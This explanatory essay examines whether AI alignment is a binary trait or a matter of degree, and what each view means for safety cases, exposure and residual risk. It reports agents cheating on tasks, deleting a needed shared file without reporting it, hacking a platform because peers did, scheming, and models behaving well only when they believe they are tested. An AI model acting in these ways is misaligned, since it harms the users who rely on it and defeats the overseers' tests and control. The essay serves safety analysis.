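# Graded and binary notions of alignment, and what each means for AI safety cases

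## What alignment, safety cases and residual risk are

AI alignment is the match between an AI system's aims or behavior and the intentions or values of the people responsible for it. A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by test results and other evidence, for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors and oil platforms for decades, but AI companies took up the idea only around 2024. Their safety cases now have to cover alignment, among other things.

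Both ideas apply when someone has to judge whether a trained model that behaves well in almost every test is safe to release. That person works from figures like those in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security company Gray Swan. One test measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

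An agent with the lowest figure behaves well more than 99% of the time. One could call it an aligned model with a minor flaw, or a misaligned model that rarely misbehaves. It isn't obvious which description is right, or whether either is enough to decide whether to release it.

### Misalignment and mere mistakes

Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Faisal writes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several programming teams use. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent freed up space, but in a way that the people who wanted the space would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

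If the agent had instead deleted the file because it misread a date and thought the file was abandoned, the other team would be just as badly off, but most people who work on alignment would put this down to a lack of skill. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, makes the same distinction. It covers actions that go against the written constitution Anthropic gives its models, or that anyone would recognise as undesirable. It leaves out "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people. An action counts even if the model had no bad intention and raised the risk of harm only as a side-effect of something else it was doing.

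The distinction between the two matters in practice because mistakes from lack of skill tend to become rarer as models improve. Misaligned actions may not become rarer, and a more skilful model is better at carrying them out. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting with fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers when run as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. It is not obvious that more skill would have prevented any of these actions.

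The line between a mistake and misalignment is less clear in practice. A log of deleted files does not show why an agent deleted them, and an agent that skips checks because its training rewarded speed is somewhere between clumsy and misaligned. People also disagree about whether alignment depends on what a system aims at or only on how it behaves, which is why the definition at the top uses "or". A mistake that falls outside alignment can still hurt someone, so a safety case for a whole system has to cover such mistakes, even if the part about alignment does not.

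### Safety cases

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much-cited definition of a safety case from a British defence standard: a structured argument, supported by evidence, meant to justify calling a system "acceptably safe" for one "specific application" in one "specific operating environment". The word "acceptably" implies that some risk will remain. The word "specific" means that a safety case for one use provides little support for another, so an argument for letting a model draft emails does not justify letting it run a power station.

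A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out these parts for industrial systems, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restates them for AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as test results, design documents and records from use. The argument explains why the evidence should lead anyone to believe the claim, so even excellent test results are not a safety case without one.

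Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The design document specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have brought the risk from every hazard as low as is reasonably practicable. The argument then covers each of the three hazards on the makers' list: the patient's blood sugar may fall too low, it may rise too high, or the pump may cause an infection. If the evidence shows that all three are under control, and the list is complete, the main claim follows.

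Hawkins then looks for flaws in the argument. The factory might build a pump that differs from the design document. Users might modify the pump, though the makers can answer that objection with tests in which the pumps proved tamper-proof. The list of hazards might also be too short, and in this example it is. Past experience with infusion pumps shows that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials, which the list doesn't mention. Allergy is therefore added as a fourth hazard, with a fourth claim in the argument to address it. Without this addition, the case would have been wrong even if the evidence about the first three hazards had been flawless.

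Safety cases spread mainly in response to accidents. Habli and colleagues trace them to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Previously, a regulator wrote rules for operators to follow. With safety cases, the regulator set goals instead, and operators, who knew their own plant best, had to work out how to meet those goals and show that they had.

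The offshore oil industry followed after a disaster on 6 July 1988 destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. According to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, the new law made it illegal from the end of November 1995 to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case. Barrell, then head of the regulator's offshore division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that an operator could weigh a risk against the cost and trouble of avoiding it, but that the burden of proof stayed with the operator.

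The regulator, HSE, states in its guidance to inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, that accepting a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". It adds that to "demonstrate" something in a safety case means to show it, not prove it.

The evidence that safety cases work seems inconclusive. In its 1995 review, HSE found evidence that offshore risk had fallen substantially, but it noted that the industry had also acted on its own after Piper Alpha. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006, had a safety case that the official inquiry, quoted by Hawkins, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". Habli and colleagues favour the method but acknowledge that industries adopt it because it looks sensible, not because anyone has conclusive evidence that it is useful. A safety case is a good way to lay out reasons, but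 its value depends on how sound they are.

### How the idea reached AI companies

In 2024 several research papers proposed safety cases for AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggested that a developer write one before a major decision such as a release, and that someone else review it before it goes to the decision-makers. Their sketch of a case for a model of that time relied on inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They expected this argument to stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards work, or bring alignment into the case by arguing that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

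The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research topic in the same year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) then wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, something close to a safety case for the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer. They wrote it as practice for commitments the company might later make, and judged the risk that misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

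Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise how the AI field has used safety cases. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes failed to crash. In their view, too many AI safety cases start when the model is finished and argue from the absence of bad behaviour in tests. The criticism is a good one, but AI developers are in a harder position than aircraft makers. Lee and colleagues note that nobody designs a large model line by line to a specification, and that its makers discover what it can do after training it. Developers therefore have less of a design to argue from and rely more on tests, and the person with the 0.8% figure has to decide how far to trust those tests.

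### Hazards, exposure and what is left over

In the safety engineering definitions that Feakins and colleagues use, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood that harm occurs with its severity if it does. In the build cache, an agent with permission to delete shared files is a hazard, and the deletion of a file that somebody needs is the hazardous event.

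The first option is to remove the hazard. Taking away the agent's permission to delete anything would do this, but the agent could then no longer clear space. If the hazard can't be removed, a developer reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. Developers do this partly by training the model and partly through safeguards, which are protective measures outside the model, such as monitoring and limits on access. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these steps, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues give an example from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. The two reported that training models to reason about written safety rules cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer who releases such a model may be accepting the remaining scheming as residual risk.

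Whether 1% is a little or a lot depends on exposure. Count each task or conversation as one episode. The misbehaviour rate is the share of episodes of a stated kind in which the system acts in a misaligned way, and exposure is the number of episodes it runs over the period that the safety case covers. With invented numbers for the cache, suppose that the agent does 200,000 clean-up jobs a year and wrongly tries to delete a needed file in one job out of 1,000. That makes 200 attempts. Suppose that an automatic check on permissions blocks 95% of them. Ten get through, and if each costs another team half a day, the residual harm is five lost working days a year. In symbols it is

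$$N \times p \times (1-b) \times s$$

where $N$ is exposure, $p$ the misbehaviour rate, $b$ the share of attempts that the safeguards block and $s$ the average severity. Few companies would hold back a useful tool over five working days. Let the same agent loose on hospital records and $s$ changes so much that the answer probably does too.

The formula is crude because it assumes that the rate in use equals the rate in tests, and that the attempts that get past the safeguards are no worse than the ones the safeguards stop. But it shows how Anthropic could describe Mythos Preview in April 2026 as apparently its best-aligned model to date and, in the same assessment, rate the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic reasoned that harm requires a model to attempt a harmful action and succeed. Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors, and so better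 at getting around restrictions, and people used it with more autonomy. Better alignment can lower $p$ while changes in the other terms raise the risk. How much risk is acceptable, and whether to put a number on it, is a separate decision.

### Sterile or clean?

So far "aligned" has had two meanings. Anthropic treats alignment as a matter of degree when it calls a model its best-aligned. In the same document, it also asks whether the model has dangerous goals that it pursues consistently and in secret, which sounds like a yes-or-no question.

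The binary notion of alignment treats it as a property that a system has or lacks, like sterility. A single living microbe is enough to make a scalpel unsterile. The graded notion treats alignment as a matter of degree, like cleanliness. A clean table has less dirt on it than a dirty one, and it can always be a bit cleaner.

Safety engineering uses both binary and graded claims. Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish deterministic arguments, such as formal proofs, which establish that a claim is true or false, from probabilistic arguments, which establish a number, such as the average time between failures. A graded property can also be stated as a true-or-false claim by setting a threshold, as in "the misbehaviour rate is below one in 10,000".

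If "aligned" is a binary term, like "sterile", the developer has to show that the model lacks a certain kind of fault. Good test results support that claim only to the extent that the tests would have revealed the fault. If "aligned" is a graded term, like "clean", the developer can admit that the model has the fault, but has to show that it appears rarely enough, and does little enough damage, for the amount of use the model will get.

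## Choosing whether to claim a trait, a degree or a rate

Suppose a company describes its shopping agent as "99% aligned". This might mean that the agent pays about 1% too much on every purchase because it slightly favours its maker's brands. It might mean that the agent shops perfectly 99 times out of 100, and the other time buys something the customer had forbidden. Or it might mean that the company's engineers are 99% sure the agent has no hidden loyalty to anyone but the customer.

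The overpayment is a degree, which measures how far the agent's goals or results fall short of a match. The share of forbidden purchases is a misbehaviour rate. The engineers' figure is the probability that a trait, or yes-or-no property, holds. A good score on one of these is little evidence of a good score on the others. For example, if overpaying counts as misbehaviour, the agent that always overpays has a misbehaviour rate of 100%, even though the amounts are too small for most customers to notice.

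### Two systems with "1% risk"

The difference between a rate and a probability becomes large once a system runs many episodes. Suppose two systems each have a "1% risk" of misalignment. The first goes wrong in 1% of its episodes, and each episode is independent of the others. The second has a 1% chance of being misaligned, in which case it goes wrong in every episode. Otherwise, it never goes wrong.

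Over a single episode the two are equally risky. Over ten episodes, the chance that the leaky system fails at least once is already 9.6%, and over a hundred it is 63%. Over a thousand it is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

which is very nearly certain. The doubtful system's chance of failing at least once stays at 1% however long it runs.

Yet both systems have an expected ten failures in 1,000 episodes. The leaky system will fail about ten times, while the doubtful system has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000. The formula for residual harm in the build-cache example, which multiplies exposure by rate and severity, gives only an average, so it doesn't distinguish the two systems.

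Which system is worse depends on the harm. If a single failure would be a disaster, the leaky system is unacceptable because it will almost certainly fail at least once, though somebody might conceivably accept the doubtful system's 1% risk. If failures are small and people can repair them one at a time, ten scattered failures are manageable, but a thousand in a row might be more than anyone can repair. The remedies also differ, since running half as many episodes halves the leaky system's expected failures but doesn't change the doubtful system's 1% risk.

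The leaky system's 1% is a property of the system, which more testing can measure more precisely. The doubtful system is already either aligned or misaligned, so its 1% describes people's uncertainty about it. For the system as defined here, one clean test would show that it is aligned. A real system that was misaligned throughout might behave well until it had something to gain by misbehaving, so a clean test would be much weaker evidence of alignment.

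Real failures are not always independent either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack as out of bounds but then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A failure rate measured on agents working alone could badly understate how often they will misbehave in a group.

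Großmann also argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. This is true of a system that fails in a small fraction of uses. But when the doubt is about whether a system has a flaw at all, heavier use increases the damage the flaw would do, not the chance that it exists.

### What the word describes

People use "aligned" to describe a model, its goals, or its behaviour in a particular setting. Anyone making a safety case has to specify which they mean, because the same system can be aligned in one sense but not another.

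*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two medical assistants built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are identical in both, but the first assistant answers without knowing about the patient's allergy. Behaviour therefore depends on the model, the software around it and the setting in which people use it, so a test of the model alone can't distinguish the two assistants.

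The surrounding software can affect different models differently, so developers can't measure its effect once and add it to any model's score. The same researchers gave three leading models a set of instructions meant to make a model help users check its answers. The instructions took one model to the top of the scale and made no difference to another. A developer who swaps in a new model therefore can't assume that the old software will have the same effect.

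A developer can still make a claim about the weights alone, but that claim has to hold for any software that someone might build around them. This makes it much stronger than a claim about a single medical assistant.

Scores that look like a property of the model can depend on the choice of test. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how often a model favours the answer labelled better in a reference set of pairs. Models tend to agree with the set more often on code than on safety questions or requests that a model should refuse. The score depends on the model, the scoring rule and the set of pairs, so a different mix of pairs would give the same model a different score.

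There is also some evidence of an underlying general trait. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) ranks models by how well they stay aligned with a task and estimates how much of the difference between them is due to ability. Ability explained 43% of the difference on professional office tasks and 50% on command-line tasks. A separate component explained another 39% on both, though the evidence for it was borderline on the office tasks. After controlling for ability, the models' ranking was still fairly consistent across domains.

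These two findings are compatible, since a model can consistently do better than other models while its own score varies from test to test. But a safety case depends on how often the model will misbehave, so a ranking that shows only that other models misbehave more is not much use.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The first half is a yes-or-no claim about the model's goals, and the second half is a claim that some misbehaviour occurs in particular contexts, with a loose limit on how much. The two claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the other.

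### One computation at a time

Six months later, Anthropic applied the term to individual computations rather than whole models. Its August 2026 risk report, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, and if it influences the output or plausibly could.

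"Latent" here means that the misalignment need not be observable. A model that schemed within one forward pass, the calculation that produces the next fragment of a word, would count even if its text looked harmless. The definition determines whether a computation is misaligned but doesn't provide a way to find out, and the reasonable person may need tools for reading a model's internal workings that don't exist yet.

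Under this definition, each computation is either misaligned or not, apart from borderline cases of what is "clearly objectionable". A model performs an enormous number of computations, and some may be misaligned, so the misalignment of the whole model is a matter of degree. A model could still be called aligned in the binary sense if none of its computations were misaligned in any context, but probably no current model would qualify. Anthropic therefore defines risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations with safeguards in place.

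It isn't clear how to count computations, though. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 forward passes in each episode, and exactly one of them is misaligned. Then 0.05% of its work is misaligned if we count forward passes, but its misbehaviour rate could be 100% if we count episodes. Anyone basing a safety case on this definition has to choose a unit before stating a rate.

Mowshowitz likes the definition but would change two things. It should refer to any developer's specification, so that it works outside Anthropic, and it should require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified after reflection. Sometimes every option breaks a law or a rule, and an agent that picks the least bad one isn't obviously misaligned. The second change seems sensible, but it makes the yes-or-no judgement harder, since people who agree that an agent broke a rule may still disagree about whether it had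 a good enough reason.

Mowshowitz also relays a point from Nate Soares, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that an AI that carelessly launches many helper agents or carelessly trains a new model may produce something misaligned without being misaligned itself. Anthropic's definition treats this carelessness as a failure of skill, so a safety case could show that every computation in a model is aligned and still miss this risk.

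The sharpest objection is to how the report sorts misalignment by breadth. The report calls misalignment pervasive if it appears over a broad range of inputs, so that testing should catch it, and context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Mowshowitz points out that the narrow condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model would behave well in nearly every test and badly in much of its real work. Its misalignment would count as context-dependent, which sounds like a small problem, even though it would be close to pervasive in use. The risk depends on how often the triggering condition comes up in use, and its rarity in tests is only weak evidence that it will be rare there.

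### Exact and approximate alignment

Computer scientists have a way of writing both notions down exactly, at least for simple robots. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, represent a person's values as a reward function $R$, which gives a score to each situation, or state, that the robot can be in. The robot follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. Write $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ for the total score that the robot can expect to collect by starting in state $s$ and following its policy, with later scores counting for less. Write $V^{*}_R(s)$ for the most that any policy could expect to collect from there. The robot is $\varepsilon$-value aligned if

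$$V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

If $\varepsilon = 0$, the robot is exactly aligned, because nothing else it could do would serve the person better. Exact alignment is binary, and allowing other values of $\varepsilon$ makes alignment a matter of degree.

Because the inequality must hold in every state, the worst state determines the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies it. For example, a perfect cleaning robot in a building with 50 rooms might earn 100 points from any starting room, while another robot earns 100 from 49 of the rooms and 60 from the last. The second robot's average shortfall is only 0.8 points, but its smallest $\varepsilon$ is 40.

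Within each state, however, $V$ is an average over what might happen. A robot that loses one point on every run and a robot that loses 10,000 points once in 10,000 runs have the same expected shortfall. So a small $\varepsilon$ does not rule out rare disasters, unless the reward function penalizes them so heavily that they dominate the average. Anyone who bases a safety case on a degree of alignment needs to check how much weight the scale gives the worst outcomes.

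Brown and colleagues separate the degree of alignment from the reliability of the test. They set one limit on the probability that the test passes a robot that falls short by more than $\varepsilon$, and another on the probability that it fails a robot that is within $\varepsilon$. People could easily confuse the two when they use the phrase "99% aligned", with one person thinking of a shortfall and another of the chance that the test is wrong.

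They also find that watching what a robot does can't establish exact alignment. In any short test, a robot that takes a bad action once in a million visits to a room looks just like one that never does. Verification becomes possible if the tester can examine the robot's goals, for instance by reading its reward function or asking which of two courses of action it prefers. The robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is best under its reward function is also best under the person's, even if the two functions differ.

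Aligned behaviour in a test isn't enough to show that a system has aligned goals. In an extreme case, a robot whose reward function gives zero to everything is indifferent between all actions. It might happen to clean every room perfectly during the test, but it would have no reason to continue afterwards.

Under stronger assumptions, a tester who can design the test environments needs only two of them to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. The robot must be perfectly rational, and its reward function must be built from features the tester knows. Nobody knows how to extract such a reward function from a large language model, and a misaligned model might lie about its preferences. For language models, these results mostly show how much a developer would need to know before claiming exact alignment.

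### Why no program can check every program

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could correctly decide whether any given AI system is aligned. They make the task easier by assuming that people already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They define a system as aligned if the judge accepts its output for every possible input.

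Even with a perfect judge of individual outputs, no checker can decide for every model whether all its outputs are acceptable. If such a checker existed, someone could build a model that runs the checker on the model's own code. The model would then give an unacceptable output to at least one input if the verdict was "aligned", and only acceptable outputs if it was "misaligned", so the checker would be wrong either way. This is an instance of Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

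The theorem is about arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is aligned, or building programs in a way that makes the proof easy, which Melo and colleagues recommend. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops, so in principle one could try every input and have the judge assess each output. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. A text of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, and the number of possible inputs of that length has 302 digits.

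An easier design puts the judge inside the system, where it checks each output as the network produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that the whole system is aligned, whatever the network does. Agents run in a loop and may never reach an output that the judge can check, but stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and it is hard to imagine one that recognises every piece of subtly sabotaged code. It is easy to write a judge for a narrow property, such as "never spends more than £50".

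Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that stopping makes one fixed system checkable but doesn't solve the problem, because no algorithm can check a safety property across all possible finite systems. An AI that rewrites itself keeps becoming a different system, and no general method can certify in advance that the next version will still be safe. Even checking one fixed system can take an impractical amount of computation, just as chess is finite but too large for any computer to work through completely.

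For someone deciding on a release, the objection about chess is the more serious of these. The decision usually concerns one model with fixed weights, so it doesn't require a method that works for every possible system. The objection about self-modification applies when the model changes after release, for example through further training. The old safety case then no longer describes the system in use.

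Claiming a rate instead of a trait does not by itself exempt a developer from the theorem. "This program misbehaves on fewer than one input in 10,000" is also a property that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can decide it for every program. Accepting some chance of error does help, because anyone can then estimate the rate, with a margin of error, by running a system on a few thousand sampled inputs with a time limit. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that such methods never give an exact guarantee, but safety cases have never had to give one.

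An estimate only covers inputs like the ones in the sample. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the rates of misbehaviour it reports from simulated scenarios. Its researchers were looking for interesting failures and tailored many scenarios to particular models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. A sample of reasonable size will also probably contain no very rare failures. Existing methods search for inputs that cause a catastrophic output, but the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, points out in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. The Center studies ways to estimate the chance of such an output without finding one.

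### Kinds and levels of alignment

Some writers divide alignment into kinds, according to whether an AI does what its user says, what the user means, what is best for the user, or what is best for everyone. These kinds don't form a scale, because they conflict. An agent told to buy cigarettes can obey or look after the user's health, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Words like "fragile" and "robust" often appear in the same lists, but they describe how easily alignment of any kind breaks. A model that follows instructions exactly is still fragile if one cleverly worded request can make it stop following them.

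Systems can also differ in motive. A system may try to do what its operator wants because it shares the operator's values, or because it gets something in return, as an employee works for a wage, and its behavior may look the same for years in either case. A safety case that relies on shared values has to establish what the system's goals are. If the case relies on a bargain instead, it has to show that the system will continue to benefit more from keeping the bargain than from breaking it, which becomes harder as the system gains other ways to get what it wants.

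Alignment can also be divided into levels, from a system that matches human values perfectly, to one that won't kill anyone, to one that won't wipe out humanity. These levels are ordered, since each rules out less than the one above it. But a system either meets a given level or doesn't, so "aligned to the second level" describes a trait with a weaker requirement, not how often the system meets it. People disagree about whether a system that meets only a lower level would be safe, and much of that dispute is about how much small differences in goals matter.

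### Aligned with whom

Claiming alignment as a trait, a degree or a rate assumes that somebody has settled what the system should be aligned with. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can settle this for broad systems, because their "principals" want different things. Principals are the people on whose behalf a system acts and the people it affects. For example, software that predicts crime learns from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been as much as where crimes have happened, so it sends more police to places that already had many. A police department might be satisfied with the software, while the residents of those places, who have the least power to correct it, might not. LaCroix concludes that alignment is "always relative and always partial", and that the useful question is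 whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up for it.

The argument that alignment is relative is strong, but it doesn't follow that alignment is partial. Whether a key fits depends on the door, but it either fits a given door or doesn't. Once a safety case names the people whose intentions count, alignment with those people could be a trait, a degree or a rate. LaCroix allows that narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can be aligned without qualification. These systems have a precise target, and few people have a stake in how they work.

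Großmann goes further and denies that alignment is a property of a model that anyone could verify. One reason is that people can change the target after the fact. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted. If transformers later did great harm, someone judging by results could call that AI misaligned all along. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Developers can do this easily enough for a safety case by writing down what counts as misbehaviour before the tests begin.

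Großmann also argues that alignment doesn't carry over from single systems to groups. Shen and colleagues tested organisations of several agents, built from models trained to follow the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude. These organisations met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann notes that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned, so the experiments don't prove that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. They are still a good reason to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

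These objections apply mainly to calling a model "aligned" without qualification. They are much weaker against a claim that specifies a use, a group of people and a kind of misbehaviour, which is the kind of claim a safety case is supposed to make. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The table shows what the shopping agent's makers would have to prove to support different claims about it.

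| What the developer claims | Example for the shopping agent | What the safety case has to prove | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait of behaviour | It never buys anything from the customer's forbidden list | No input, in any permitted setting, leads to a forbidden purchase, which usually takes a filter or a formal proof | Whether the list is complete |
| A trait of goals | It has no hidden loyalty to anyone but the customer | The evidence would have revealed a hidden loyalty if there were one | Careless or impulsive misbehaviour with no goal behind it |
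| A degree | From any starting point, its purchases cost at most 1% more than the best choice | The scale captures what customers care about, and the limit holds in the worst situation as well as on average | Whether the shortfall is many small losses or a rare large one |
| A rate | It makes a forbidden purchase in fewer than one episode in 10,000 | The test episodes resemble real ones and are numerous enough, and the resulting harm is tolerable at the expected exposure | Failures that appear only under conditions missing from the tests |
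| The probability of a trait | There is a 99% chance that it has no hidden loyalty | The evidence justifies a doubt as small as 1%, and a 1% chance of the worst case is acceptable | Which of the two cases is true |

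## Judging whether a nearly aligned system is nearly safe

A developer who claims a degree of alignment, or a low misbehaviour rate, usually hopes that the harm will be small too. This is true of the shopping agent that overpays by 1%, since its customers lose about 1% of what they spend and halving the error halves the loss. But a small shortfall can also cause total failure, as with a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river and so carries no traffic to the other side.

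As misalignment increases, harm rises gradually for the shopping agent but jumps at a threshold for the bridge. If AI systems are like the shopping agent, a safety case can include a known flaw and show that the resulting harm is tolerable. If they are like the bridge, the case has to show that the system is on the safe side of the threshold, and a small mistake in measuring alignment could be fatal. We can't tell which applies just from the fact that alignment is graded, because the length of a bridge is graded too.

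Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think alignment comes in degrees, but that partial alignment "is still likely to be catastrophic". They explain this on a page titled *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task). They think designers who really knew what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they argue that an AI might behave nicely 95% of the time today for many reasons, and that most of those reasons give no assurance about how it would behave with much more power.

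The view that a nearly aligned system is not nearly safe needs an argument that small errors in a powerful system's goals lead to very bad outcomes. It also needs an argument that developers won't find and fix those errors while their systems are still weak.

### Goals with something missing

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* holds that unless the future inherits human morals in reliable detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". *Complexity of value*, a wiki page on the same idea, compares human values to a phone number, because dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. A future with every human value except novelty, for instance, might consist of people reliving one perfect experience forever.

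The analogy assumes what it is supposed to show, that values work like phone numbers. They might work more like map coordinates, where a tiny error takes you next door. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes usually have small effects, for example when a smooth, bowl-shaped function measures how far the world is from ideal. But some small changes are disastrous. Putting a minus sign in front of a goal changes only one symbol, but a system pursuing the new goal will look for the worst outcome instead of the best.

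A designer is more likely to leave something out of a goal than to get a sign wrong, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The person gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in goal that includes only some of the attributes. The robot improves its proxy score until it can do no better, taking resources from the attributes the proxy omits.

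The theorem states that pursuing any such proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every $u$.) Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

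Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They value the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds three invented details: the starting values, a rule that nothing can fall below zero, and a final column for designers who multiply the four attributes instead of adding them.

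| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value as a sum | True value as a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| Finished | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so early tests would look excellent. The final 1% gain in the proxy score then reduces the sum by about 12% and the product to zero. Designers who measure value by the product regard a site with no community well-being as worthless, however much money it makes. The phone number analogy fits their values well, but it fits poorly for designers who use the sum.

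Now suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives diversity and well-being only 90% of their proper weight. A perfect optimiser would reach a sum of 19.97 out of 20 and a product of about 618 out of 625. These losses are very small, whereas leaving an attribute out of the proxy causes a large loss.

Even this depends on diminishing returns, which the squares build into the example. If the site could always swap one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, the robot would leave no diversity or well-being, even if the proxy gave them 99% of their proper weight, and the product would again be zero. So the similarity between two goals is a poor guide to harm unless you also know how the system can trade one good for another. The $\varepsilon$ in $\varepsilon$-value alignment avoids this problem because it measures the value lost, not the difference between the goals.

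Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the bad outcome. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or the person can keep updating the proxy to list whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the updates. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against giving a powerful system a fixed goal, but a much weaker one against a system whose goal people can still change.

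### How capability changes the tolerance

A robot that is bad at its job will never reach the last row of the table. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a model on this observation. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two cases.

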